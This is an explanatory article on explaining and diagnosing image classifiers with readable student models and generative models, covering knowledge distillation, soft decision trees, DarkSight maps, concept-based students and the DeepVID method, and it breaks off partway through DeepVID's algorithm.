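# Explaining and diagnosing image classifiers with student models and generative models

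## What does it mean to explain a classifier with a student model?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "cat" or "9". Nearly all accurate classifiers are neural networks. An optimisation procedure fits a network's weights, a very large set of numbers, to labelled pictures, so nobody writes its rules by hand, and its outputs don't show how it reached them. One way to explain the network is to train another model, simple enough for a person to read, to reproduce its outputs, and then to read that model. The original network is called the teacher and the readable copy is called the student. Generative models, which produce new images resembling the ones they trained on, are useful because a student needs pictures to learn from, and because an invented or slightly altered picture can expose a mistake that the available photographs miss.

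### From pixels to probabilities

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a convenient small example. Each picture is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, which a program reads as a list of 784 numbers. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a network on 60,000 of these pictures, with two hidden layers of 1,200 units each. A unit in the first layer multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The units of the second layer do the same with the 1,200 outputs of the first. The network then computes ten weighted sums of the second layer's outputs, one for each digit. These sums, called logits, are raw scores that can be positive or negative and need not add up to a fixed total. Classifiers for photographs have many more layers but the same general structure, which *A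 Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes as one part that extracts features from the image and another that turns the features into a class.

The softmax function then converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponentials make every score positive, and the division makes the scores add up to 1. The resulting probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 20 to every logit doesn't change them.

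Inspecting this network's roughly 2.4 million weights does little to explain its decisions. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) gives three reasons. First, one can see which pixels activate a unit in the first hidden layer and which classes a unit in the last hidden layer raises or lowers, but for units in the layers between, neither the causes nor the effects are meaningful to a person. Second, a unit's effect depends on the activity of all the other units in its layer, so it has no fixed function that could be found by studying it alone. Third, networks rely on many weak regularities in the data, and the weights don't show which are real and which are accidents of the training sample. Frosst and Hinton thought it "wise to abandon the idea" of understanding a decision through its hidden units. Many researchers have kept trying, but the student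 approach starts by accepting Frosst and Hinton's conclusion.

### Distillation

Knowledge distillation is the usual way to make a student copy its teacher. It trains the student to approximate the teacher's outputs on a set of images, which do not need true labels.

There is a snag, which Wang and Yoon (2020), in *Knowledge Distillation and Student-Teacher Learning for Visual Intelligence*, describe: a confident teacher often puts nearly all of its probability on one class, and then its output holds hardly more information than the label did. Hinton and his co-authors got round this by dividing the logits by a number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

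$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Take a handwritten 9, and suppose for simplicity that the classifier has only three classes.

| Digit | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.23 |

The ranking is the same in both columns. At T = 1, the probability of a 7 is so small that a student could get it wrong by a factor of ten with very little effect on its loss. At T = 10, the student has three sizeable numbers to match, and they show that this 9 is closer to a 4 than to a 7 by the teacher's measure. A different 9, with logits of 8, 2 and 6, would have the same label but quite different softened values. Because the experimenter chose the temperature, the softened values are useful only for comparing classes with one another, and the 0.23 does not mean there is a 23% chance that the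 digit is a 7.

The full training loss, in the form that Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, still use, is

$$L = \alpha\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(T)\,\|\,q(T)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\, q(1)\big)$$

Here $p$ stands for the teacher's probabilities, $q$ for the student's, and $y$ for the true label. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows as they differ more. CE is the cross-entropy with the true label, which is minus the logarithm of the student's probability for the correct class. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms, and when $\alpha = 1$ the true labels are not used. The 2015 paper used cross-entropy for the teacher's part as well. This does not affect training, because cross-entropy is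 the KL divergence plus the teacher's entropy, which does not depend on the student.

The factor $T^2$ keeps the teacher's influence from weakening relative to the true labels as the temperature rises. The slope of the teacher's part of the loss with respect to a student logit is $(q_i - p_i)/T$, and at high temperatures $q_i - p_i$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/T$, so the slope shrinks roughly as $1/T^2$. Hinton and colleagues also showed that if $T$ is large and both models' logits average zero on each image, distillation amounts to fitting the teacher's logits by least squares. Ba and Caruana had already trained students this way in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2014).

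The MNIST experiments of Hinton and colleagues show how much a student can learn from a teacher's softened outputs. A network with 800 units per hidden layer made 146 test errors when trained on the labels alone, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's outputs at a temperature of 20. The large network made 67. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected a single parameter, its bias against that class. It had learned about 3s only from the small probabilities of 3 that the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

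### From smaller models to readable ones

Distillation had little to do with explanation at first. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006), whose "model compression" is its direct ancestor, wanted smaller, faster models for devices with little memory or computing power, such as hearing aids. The 2015 paper was also motivated by deployment, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (Mansourian, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2025) still presents the technique mainly as a way to cut the cost of running large models.

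Copying a network into a model that people can read is the older idea. In *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), Craven and Shavlik queried a trained network with real and artificial examples and grew a decision tree from its predictions. They capped the tree at 15 internal nodes so that a person could follow it. In 2017, Frosst and Hinton combined the two ideas by using a network's output probabilities to distill it into a tree.

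What separates the readable student from the cheap one is the kind of model one allows it to be. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives the general recipe as a minimisation:

$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; L(g, h) + \lambda R(g)$$

The teacher is $h$, and the student $g$ must come from a family $\mathcal{G}$ of models that people can follow, such as short decision trees or linear models with few terms. $L$ measures how far the student differs from the teacher, $R$ measures how complicated the student is, and $\lambda$ sets how much closeness to trade for simplicity.

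A small convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, is not in that family. In *Transferring Visual Explanations*, Czufarow and Babin (2026) distilled a 152-layer photograph classifier into a 34-layer one with about a third of the parameters. They had to compute heatmaps to find out what the student was responding to, just as they did for the teacher. Having few layers does not help much either. One of Ba and Caruana's image students had very few layers but 30,000 non-linear units and about 70 million parameters.

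A linear student, by contrast, is about as readable as a model of images can be. It computes each class score as a sum of pixels times weights, plus a constant, so anyone can check how much each pixel contributed. But a single linear model probably can't match a good classifier on all the images the classifier handles.

### One student for everything, or one for each image

There are two ways to use a student. A global student copies the teacher over the whole data set, in the hope of showing how the teacher behaves in general. *REALM* (2026) states the usual difficulty, that one readable model often cannot capture the logic of a highly non-linear network without losing accuracy. A local student copies the teacher only on images close to one chosen image, in the hope that even a complicated function is nearly linear over a small enough region, so that a linear model is good enough. LIME,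 which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, is the best-known local method. Frosst and Hinton rightly objected that it needs a new student for every region one wants to understand, because the weights of a student made for one image of a 9 need not hold for another.

A local student also needs the teacher to classify neighbours, which are images similar to the chosen one. If there were only one image to fit, infinitely many linear models with 784 weights per class would match the teacher perfectly but differ in which pixels they weight most heavily. Changing pixels at random can produce any number of extra images, but most of them are the same digit with noise added. A generative model can produce variations that still look like handwriting.

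The variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013, consists of two networks that train together. The encoder takes an image and outputs a short list of bell curves, perhaps twenty of them, each with a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. The program draws one random value from each curve, and these values form the latent vector. The decoder takes the latent vector and produces an image. Training minimises

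$$\text{reconstruction error} \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\right)$$

The reconstruction error measures how far the decoder's image is from the original. The sum is again a KL divergence, this time between the encoder's bell curves and a standard one with mean 0 and spread 1. With the reconstruction error alone, the encoder could give every image its own tiny, isolated spot, and a latent vector from the gap between two spots might decode to a meaningless image. The KL term penalizes this isolation. It is about 3.8 for a curve with mean 2 and spread 0.1, and 0 for the standard curve. But if every image had the standard curve, the latent vector would contain no information about the image, and the decoder could not rebuild it. Training balances the two terms so that the curves of similar images overlap, and a small step in the latent vector usually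 produces a small and plausible change in the image.

To make neighbours for an image of a 9, one encodes it with a VAE, nudges the latent vector many times, and decodes each result. Small nudges produce 9s with a wider loop or a different slant, and larger ones produce shapes between a 9 and a 4. The teacher classifies these images, and the student trains on the teacher's outputs. DeepVID (Wang, Gou, Zhang, Yang and Shen, 2019) combines a VAE with a linear student in this way. The VAE's loss does not involve the teacher, so the VAE alone determines which images count as close.

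The student's weights for one class can then be displayed as an image, with one colour for pixels that raise the score when they get brighter and another for pixels that lower it. This is a form of saliency map, which marks each pixel by its estimated importance to a prediction. Most saliency maps don't use a student. The simplest sort measures how much the teacher's class score would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Grad-CAM, which Czufarow and Babin used, works from the last convolutional layer instead and gives a coarse heatmap of regions. Wan and colleagues warn that explanations worked out after training may not reflect the model's real reasoning. A linear student's map describes the student exactly, but it may not describe the teacher accurately.

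### Accuracy, agreement and faithfulness

Accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly. Agreement is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's, whether the teacher is right or wrong. Craven and Shavlik reported both and called agreement "fidelity", a term much of the literature still uses. On a set of heart-disease records, their teacher network was 84.5% accurate and the student tree was 81.8% accurate, and the two gave the same answer on 94.1% of the test records.

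Accuracy is the right measure for a student that will replace its teacher because it needs less compute. It can mislead when the student is used to find the teacher's faults, because a good copy has to include them. Ba and Caruana point out that a student that mimics its teacher perfectly makes exactly the same mistakes. The true-label term of the distillation loss can work against this goal. Hinton and colleagues found the term helpful because a small student cannot match its teacher exactly, and it classifies better if it errs toward the correct answer. But such a student makes the teacher look better than it is. Some of the students that Suh and Jha trained on tabular data were more accurate than their teachers, which is excellent for deployment but requires the student to disagree with its teacher on some inputs.

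An explanation is faithful if it correctly states what the teacher's prediction depends on, which is a stricter requirement than agreement. Suppose a teacher labels photographs "ship" whenever they contain open water, and a student does so whenever they contain a hull. If every ship in the test set is at sea and every photograph of open water contains a ship, the two agree perfectly, but the student's explanation of the teacher is false. Frosst and Hinton acknowledged this possibility, writing that their tree mimics the network's outputs but "works in a completely different way". This was not a problem for them because they proposed using the tree in place of the network, and the tree does explain its own decisions. Anyone who keeps using the network and presents the tree as its explanation must also assume that both depend on the same features of the image.

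*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats any explanation as a simpler model whose quality is measured by its error over a chosen set of queries about the system, including queries about cause and effect. Agreement on the test photographs covers only one fairly narrow set of queries. The hull student fails on another set, which tests how the teacher would classify an image if the water were gone. When the ship is edited into a dry dock, the teacher no longer assigns the label, but the student still does.

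## What can a student of the whole classifier show?

A linear model over pixels is probably too weak to serve as a global student, so researchers have tried decision trees, two-dimensional maps, and models whose inputs are named parts of objects, such as wheels and windows, rather than pixels. The type of student strongly affects what a person can learn from it.

### Decision trees

An ordinary decision tree sends an image left or right at each node until it arrives at a leaf, which holds the prediction. In the soft decision tree of Frosst and Hinton, each turn is a matter of probability. Every inner node $i$ has a filter $w_i$, with one weight per pixel, and a constant $b_i$. An image $x$ goes right with probability

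$$p_i(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(x \cdot w_i + b_i)}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ makes the turns more decisive. Multiplying the probabilities of the turns along a path gives $P^\ell(x)$, the probability of reaching leaf $\ell$. The leaf holds a list of class probabilities, $Q^\ell$, which is the same for every image that gets there. Frosst and Hinton call the leaves "bigots" for this reason.

Because the turns are soft, a small change to a filter changes the output slightly, and gradient descent can train the whole tree at once. Training minimises

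$$L(x) = -\sum_\ell P^\ell(x) \sum_k T_k \log Q^\ell_k$$

(The paper prints another logarithm around the sum, which looks like a mistake because that logarithm's argument would be negative.) The target $T$ is the true label for a tree trained without a teacher, and a mixture of the true label and the teacher's probabilities for a distilled tree. Some nodes often got stuck sending almost every image the same way, so Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for uneven splits. They halved the penalty at each level down the tree, because a lower node may receive two digits in unequal numbers, so an uneven split there can be correct.

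The explanation for a prediction is the series of filters along the most probable path through the tree, each shown as a picture. At one of the lowest nodes in a tree of depth 4, the only likely digits are 3 and 8, and the filter responds to ink in the two gaps in a 3 that are closed in an 8. Averaging over all the leaves would have made the tree slightly more accurate, but every explanation would then have to include every filter in the tree.

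The teacher, a convolutional network, was 99.21% accurate on MNIST. A tree of depth 8 reached 94.45% when trained on the labels alone and 96.76% with distillation, which closed about half of the gap to the teacher. On positions from the board game Connect 4, distillation raised the tree's accuracy from 78.63% to 80.60%. The filter at the top of that tree separated games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre.

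Frosst and Hinton do not report how often the tree agrees with its teacher, but the accuracies they give set limits on it. On MNIST, the teacher is wrong on 0.79% of the test images and the tree on 3.24%, so they must disagree on between 2.45% and 4.03% of the images, which is quite good agreement. On a harder set of capital letters, described by simple numerical attributes, a group of networks is 95.9% accurate and the distilled tree 81.0%, so they disagree on at least 14.9% of the letters.

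The tree is also less readable than the 3-and-8 filter suggests. At depth 8 it has 255 filters of 784 weights each, or about 200,000 numbers. A person can follow the eight filters that explain one prediction, but a global student is meant to show the teacher's behaviour in general, and few people could take in all 255. The filters near the top separate mixed groups of digits, and probably can't be described as simply as "closes the gaps in a 3".

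*Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (Liu, Wang and Matwin, 2018) uses an ordinary decision tree, in which each node compares one pixel with a threshold. Such a tree normally outputs a class and has no logits to match to the teacher's, so the paper treats the task as regression. Each leaf stores the average of the teacher's ten logits over the training images that reach it, and each split uses the pixel and threshold that keep the logits on each side as close as possible to that side's average. A softmax then turns the stored logits into probabilities. The teacher was 99.25% accurate on MNIST.

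| Depth of tree | Accuracy, distilled from logits | Accuracy, trained on labels (better of two splitting rules) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 71.2% | 68.5% |
| 8 | 81.3% | 80.1% |
| 10 | 86.6% | 84.5% |

Liu and colleagues limited their tree to depth 10 because they thought deeper trees too hard for people to follow. Removing the limit raised the distilled tree's accuracy only to 88.28%, so depth is not the main obstacle. Each node tests a single pixel, which is poor evidence about handwriting because moving a digit two pixels to the left can change the outcome at many nodes. A soft tree handles such shifts better because every node weighs all 784 pixels, but this also makes its nodes harder to read.

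### A map of the teacher's outputs

*Interpreting Deep Classifiers by Visual Distillation of Dark Knowledge* (Xu, Park and colleagues, 2018) introduced DarkSight, which draws one dot for each image rather than stating rules about pixels. The dot's position encodes all the class probabilities the teacher assigns to that image. DarkSight is intended for analysts who want to know where a trained classifier is unreliable before deploying it.

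The method starts by recording the teacher's probabilities $p_i$ for some 10,000 images that the teacher did not train on. Each image gets a point $y_i$ in the plane, and the student reads only these points. It is a naive Bayes classifier, which gives each class $k$ a prior probability $c_k$ and a hill on the plane with centre $\mu_k$ and shape $\Sigma_k$. The hill is a t-distribution, a bell curve with heavy tails. The student's probability for class $k$ is the height of that class's hill at the point, as a share of all the heights:

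$$q_i(k) = \frac{c_k\, t(y_i; \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}{\sum_j c_j\, t(y_i; \mu_j, \Sigma_j)}$$

Training minimises the average difference between teacher and student, with the KL divergence taken in both directions:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_i\|q_i) + \mathrm{KL}(q_i\|p_i)\big]$$

Ordinary distillation trains the student on fixed inputs. DarkSight adjusts both the student and its input points, which is why such a simple student can fit the classifier's predictions.

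Xu and colleagues wanted the map to have four properties. Images with the same predicted class should form a cluster, with the teacher's confidence falling from the centre outward. Clusters should be close together if the teacher often confuses their classes. Images with unusual probabilities should stand apart, and neighbouring points should have similar probabilities. t-SNE, the usual tool for drawing such maps, is designed only for the last of these, to keep each image's near neighbours close. It doesn't use a student classifier, and it often leaves clean gaps between clusters even when many images are close to the teacher's decision boundary.

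The difference was visible on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. DarkSight drew a curve of points from "plane" to "bird", along which the teacher's probability shifted smoothly from one class to the other. Xu and colleagues picked 38 uncertain images from this curve and found them on top of one another in a small area of the t-SNE plots. But when t-SNE worked from the teacher's probabilities, points very close together in its plot were more similar than those in DarkSight's. DarkSight also sometimes put commonly confused classes far apart, although clusters that touched tended to be confusable.

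An analyst can find odd cases quickly on such a map. One MNIST digit at the edge of its cluster had a probability of 0.52 for 5 and 0.44 for 0. Some 2s that the teacher had mistaken for 7s lay close together, and they had long top strokes and no curl at the bottom. Sparse areas of the map can also point to unusual predictions. "Cat 0.95, dog 0.03" and "cat 0.95, airplane 0.03" are equally confident by the usual entropy measure, but the second is much stranger, and the density of points around an image can reflect this difference.

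The top class of DarkSight's two-dimensional student matched the teacher's for 99.9% of the images on MNIST, 99.7% on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. These figures don't show that it copies the teacher better than the trees do, because a tree has to work out the class from the image, while DarkSight places each point using the teacher's output for that image. The percentages are also for the same images it was fitted to, and it cannot classify a new image until the teacher has done so. The map therefore shows which images the teacher treats alike, but not what in the images makes it do so. The missing curl on the misclassified 2s is a plausible cause of the errors, but testing it requires another method.

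### Students that read concepts

A readable student needs inputs that mean something on their own, such as a colour or an age (*Concept Embedding Analysis*, 2022). Medical records often have such inputs, and Shamir's *Soft Decision Tree classifier* (2025) demonstrates a new implementation of Frosst and Hinton's tree on heart-failure data. A pixel in a photograph has no such meaning. Usually, therefore, one model scores the image for concepts, such as "wheel" or "striped", and the student is trained to predict the teacher's output from those scores. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), for example, distills the step from concepts to classes into a small sum of shallow trees. Each concept is either on or off, and each rule combines at most three concepts.

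An early version for photographs, *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively* (2018), approximated the teacher's score by a weighted sum of concept scores, and a second network computed separate weights for each image. That network could put all the weight on very few concepts, so the method also needed prior weights to prevent this. In *Towards Black-Box Explainability with Gaussian Discriminant Knowledge Distillation* (2021), Haselhoff, Kronenberger and colleagues objected that there was no good way to choose or interpret those priors, and replaced them with distributions measured from data.

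Their teacher was a person detector, and their data were more than 247,000 image crops with the detector's confidence that each showed a person. A separate network scored every crop for six concepts: torso, hand, foot, leg, arm and head. For each concept $j$, one bell curve describes its scores $z_j$ in crops with a person, and another in crops without. If the concepts are independent within each class, the log-odds of "person" are a sum:

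$$\log\frac{p(\text{person}\mid z)}{p(\text{no person}\mid z)} = \sum_j \log\frac{p(z_j\mid \text{person})}{p(z_j\mid \text{no person})} + \log\frac{p(\text{person})}{p(\text{no person})}$$

Each term in the sum is one concept's contribution. Suppose that torso scores average 8 in crops with a person and −6 in crops without, with a standard deviation of 4 in both. A torso score of −4 then contributes $(2^2 - 12^2)/(2 \cdot 4^2)$, or about −4.4, which divides the odds of a person by about 80. A bar chart of six such numbers is easy to read. (The independence assumption is doubtful, since arms and torsos usually appear together and the sum then counts partly the same evidence twice.)

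With fixed curves this is an ordinary statistical classifier, called Gaussian discriminant analysis, which does not copy the teacher. The student therefore has an encoder, a neural network that looks at the crop and shifts the curves for that crop alone. Its loss has two terms:

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(p_s\|p_t) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid y,x)\,\|\,p(z\mid y)\big)$$

The first pulls the student's output $p_s$ toward the teacher's $p_t$, and the second pulls the shifted curves $q$ back toward the measured ones.

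Haselhoff and colleagues illustrate the result with a partly hidden pedestrian whom the detector missed. The teacher's confidence was 0.00, and the student matched it more closely, at 0.03, than the classifier with fixed curves, at 0.54. But both classifiers used the same six concept scores, so the whole drop from 0.54 to 0.03, about 3.6 in log-odds, came from the encoder. The bars add up to the student's output, but the reason a body part counts for so much in this particular crop is inside the encoder, which is a 50-layer network.

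Haselhoff and colleagues acknowledge that an unrestrained encoder could ignore the concepts completely, but they found that it shifted most curves only a little. The exceptions were the curves for legs and feet. Their scores have two peaks, which a single bell curve fits badly, so some of the shifting only corrects that poor fit. Over the whole test set, the student's confidence had a correlation of 0.81 with the teacher's. With the fixed curves alone, which are the readable part of the student, the correlation was still 0.69.

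Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks*, added the arrangement of the parts, because a ladder, a bumper and four wheels make a fire engine only if they are in roughly the right places. Their method cuts images of a class into segments, groups the segments by the teacher's internal features, and keeps the most important groups as that class's concepts. For a new image, it builds one graph per candidate class, with the concepts it finds as nodes and their relative positions on the edges. The student is a neural network that takes these graphs as input and learns to reproduce the teacher's class scores. During training, Ge and colleagues randomly masked one of the concepts in the image so that the student would also learn how the teacher's scores change when a part is missing.

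A person reads coloured graphs that show which parts and relations counted for or against each class. In one case Xception, a well-known photograph classifier, labelled a fire engine "ambulance", and the graph showed that the wheel area counted against "fire engine". Ge and colleagues pasted in the wheel area from another fire engine that had a high score, and Xception then gave the right label. They repeated this on 119 misclassified images. Xception still misclassified 5 after edits based on the graphs, compared with 117 after pasting in random patches and 115 after replacing parts already marked as good in the graphs. This is better evidence than agreement between student and teacher, because it tests the edits on the teacher itself.

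They also deliberately gave a classifier a fault to see if the graphs would reveal it. They trained it on toy buses, military vehicles and tanks, each class in a single pose, and it was 50% accurate on a test set with all three poses. For most mistakes, the graphs showed the right parts in the wrong relation to one another. Adding 450 pictures of military vehicles in all three poses raised accuracy to 60%, while adding 450 in the original pose had no effect.

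The graphs are less transparent than they look, though. The student is itself a neural network, and the colours come from its gradients, much as a saliency map comes from the teacher's. The method also discards any region that a Grad-CAM heatmap of the teacher marks as unimportant, so if the heatmap wrongly marks the background as unimportant, the background will not appear in any graph.

### What readability costs

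*ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) measures the trade-off most clearly. It groups the 365 classes of one scene classifier more coarsely or more finely, and tries to copy each version with a sparse linear student. The student's inputs are 112 attributes that people labelled in the images, such as "sky" and "bed".

When the teacher classified scenes only as indoor or outdoor, the student matched 95.7% of its outputs using six attributes: sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling. With 16 scene categories, the student used 29 attributes and matched 46.2%. Part of this drop came from using data other than the teacher's own, since even a linear model with access to the teacher's internal features matched only 78.0% on these images. Agreement also varied widely between the 16 categories, which an average would hide. The attribute student recovered 99% of the teacher's "home or hotel"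 predictions but none in seven other categories, perhaps because the data contained few such scenes.

ELUDE then adds a few unnamed features from inside the teacher. Adding eight raised agreement on the 16 categories to over 75%. The unnamed features are few enough to examine. In a version with four, the images that most strongly activated one of them showed castle-like buildings, which none of the attributes described.

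People can use only a limited number of attributes, which restricts how far labelling more of them could help close the gap. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that explanations became much less useful to people beyond about 32 concepts, while existing methods used hundreds or thousands. It also found that many concepts are harder for a model to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain.

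The other way to raise agreement is to make the student more complicated in ways users don't see. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that this made several methods that discover their own concepts look both readable and faithful. Users saw a few concepts with importance scores, but the evaluation used a complicated model to recover the teacher's output from those concepts, which no user could do mentally. Kumar and Ahuja proposed checking that explanations with random concepts score worse, and the earlier measures failed this check. When they replaced the complicated students with a linear one, many visually appealing explanations turned out not to be faithful. They did not test Haselhoff's encoder, but it seems open to the same criticism.

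### Explaining most images and marking the rest

One reply to this is that a student need not cover every image, as long as it is clear which ones it leaves out. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting the share of test cases with an acceptable fit and flagging the regions where a global student is unreliable. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes hybrid models based on the same principle, in which a readable component handles one region of the inputs.

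Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, worked this out for image classifiers. They suspected that a network contains several simple models, each valid for some of the images. Their method trains a selector and a readable "expert" together. The selector reads the concepts $c$ in an image and outputs $\pi^k(c)$, the probability of sending the image to expert $g^k$, which states its predictions as logical rules over concepts. The loss for the $k$-th expert is

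$$\ell\big(f^{k-1}(x),\, g^k(c)\big)\; \pi^k(c) \prod_{i<k}\big(1 - \pi^i(c)\big)$$

Here $f^{k-1}$ is the network still to be explained and $\ell$ is the mismatch between it and the expert. The remaining factors restrict the loss to images that earlier experts rejected and this one accepts. Since a selector could keep the loss low by accepting only a few easy images, each expert must also cover a minimum share of images. A new network then learns what the expert could not explain, and the procedure repeats until the experts cover at least 90% of the images or the new network's accuracy falls below 70%.

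The rules differ from expert to expert. For the bay-breasted warbler, one expert relied on a solid belly pattern, another on a multicoloured back and a third on grey legs. A single concept model gave the same generic rule for every bird of that species.

| Images and teacher | Teacher's accuracy | One concept model for all images | Experts (share covered) | Experts plus leftover network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
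| Birds, ResNet-101 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.86 (90%) | 0.84 |
| Birds, vision transformer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.91 (95%) | 0.90 |
| Animals, ResNet-101 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.87 (91%) | 0.86 |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the experts do about as well as the teacher, which is a little generous. The table gives accuracy rather than agreement, and the experts' figure excludes the leftover images while the teacher's includes them. The leftover images are the hardest, and the original teacher did badly on them too, so the teacher was presumably more accurate on the images the experts cover than the table shows.

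The images left without an explanation are hard ones, which is useful for deciding which predictions to trust, because they are largely the images that a person should check anyway. It is a drawback for finding out why the teacher fails, because explanations are missing where its mistakes are most common. Partial coverage is still clearly better than a global student that is wrong about the same images without any warning. But the selector only marks images that the experts fit badly. It cannot detect an expert that reproduces the teacher's output for a different reason than the teacher's, a problem that affects every kind of student.

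### Concepts that nobody supplied

Ghosh and colleagues also used their experts to find a shortcut. They trained a classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds on pictures in which the background usually matched the type of bird. It recognised 96% of waterbirds on water but only 67% of those on land. The rule for one misclassified waterbird included "forest". They then removed background information from the network's features, fine-tuned it, and trained new experts to copy the repaired network. These experts recognised 89% of waterbirds on water and 91of those on land, and their rules included no backgrounds. "Forest" could appear in a rule only because it was on the list of concepts. If the list had contained only bird parts, the experts' rules would have had to account for the same behaviour using beaks and wings, or leave those images out.

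*Concept frustration* (2026) makes the general point that a model restricted to known concepts may become less accurate than the unrestricted network when a task depends strongly on unknown ones. Misleading concept scores are harder to notice than this loss of accuracy. According to *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), errors in the concept labels do no harm if they are unrelated to the features the network has learned, but systematic errors do. For example, if a wheel detector also responds to tarmac, and the teacher relies on tarmac, the student will attribute tarmac's effect to wheels.

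*OCCAM* (2026) uses neither a student nor a fixed list of concepts. It proposes concepts separately for each image, removes them from the image one at a time, and records how the teacher's prediction changes. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) keeps a list of concepts but builds several readable experts into the classifier itself, so there is no separate teacher that they could misrepresent.

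*AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) also uses a student, but one that learns its own concepts. The teacher is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. For one class at a time, AtomEx learns to sort the patches into groups by the teacher's internal description of them, at first with the help of a flexible network whose only input is maps of the groups. It then freezes the groups and replaces that network with a scorecard. The scorecard adds a few points for each group that covers enough of the image, and assigns the image to the class if the total is high enough. The scorecard for "school bus" requires 5 points. One bus scores 14, from groups such as window rows, yellow panels and roof signs, and an ambulance scores 2, for its wheels.

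Across twenty randomly chosen classes, the cards agreed with the teacher 98.4% of the time, giving equal weight to the images the teacher accepts and those it rejects. The flexible network reached 98.9%, so moving to simple addition lowered agreement by only half a percentage point. A person interpreted and named the groups afterwards, and one group on the school-bus card turned out to be the road underneath. Tredowicz and colleagues say they have not shown that the cards recover the teacher's causal mechanism, or that people can learn to use them unaided.

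The 98.4% agreement is also high largely because most randomly chosen photographs look nothing like a school bus, which makes the comparisons easy. When the rejected images came from the five classes closest to the target in the teacher's final layer, agreement fell to 85% for school buses and 67% for beagles, compared with 50% for guessing.

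## How does DeepVID explain and diagnose a single prediction?

Global students tend to fit worst on the hard images that an analyst most wants to understand. *DeepVID* (Wang, Gou and colleagues, 2019) instead trains a local student for one image at a time, often one that the teacher got wrong. The work was motivated by safety-critical uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, where people need some idea of how a model works before they can trust it.

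Four of DeepVID's five authors also patented the method for the payment company Visa. The application, *Method, System, and Computer Program Product for Local Approximation* (Gou, Wang and colleagues, 2020), gives two reasons not to probe a classifier by altering pixels directly. An image has so many pixels that sampling their combinations is inefficient, and the altered images may not depict anything, which could bias a student trained on them. DeepVID therefore alters the latent vector of a VAE instead. It uses only the teacher's inputs and outputs, so it could also explain classifiers that aren't neural networks, such as random forests. The patent, granted in 2023 under the same title, includes the algorithm as fourteen lines of pseudocode.

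### The algorithm, line by line

DeepVID starts with the image of interest $x$, a trained teacher, and a VAE trained on the same sort of images. The user sets the number of neighbours $n$, the temperature $T$ and a sampling percentage $s$.

Line 1 encodes $x$ as a latent vector $z$. (The pseudocode leaves open whether $z$ holds the means of the encoder's bell curves or a random draw from them. The means seem the better choice, because the same image would then always have the same neighbours.)

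Line 2 sets a band around $z$ in each dimension. If dimension $j$ takes values over a range of width $R_j$, its band has width $B_j = sR_j$, where $s$ is the sampling percentage. For example, if a dimension runs from −3 to 3 and $s$ is 15%, the band is 0.9 wide, and the program samples from 0.45 below the image's own value to 0.45 above it.

Line 3 divides the band into $n$ equal steps, and after two lines that create empty lists, a loop moves through the steps one at a time. The latent vector of neighbour $i$ is

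$$z^{(i)} = z - \frac{B}{2} + i\,\frac{B}{n}, \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, n-1$$

The decoder turns each of these vectors into an image, and the program records the teacher's logits for that image. With 512 neighbours, the steps in the example are about 0.002 wide, so a person could not tell consecutive neighbours apart. At $i = 256$ the added terms cancel, so the neighbour is the VAE's reconstruction of $x$. The original image is never among the neighbours, so the student learns only from the VAE's versions of it.

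Line 13 trains the linear student, which for MNIST has a table of 784 × 10 weights and a constant for each digit. Training brings the student's softened probabilities $q$ close to the teacher's, $p$, by minimising the cross-entropy

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{c} p_c^{(i)}(T)\,\log q_c^{(i)}(T)$$

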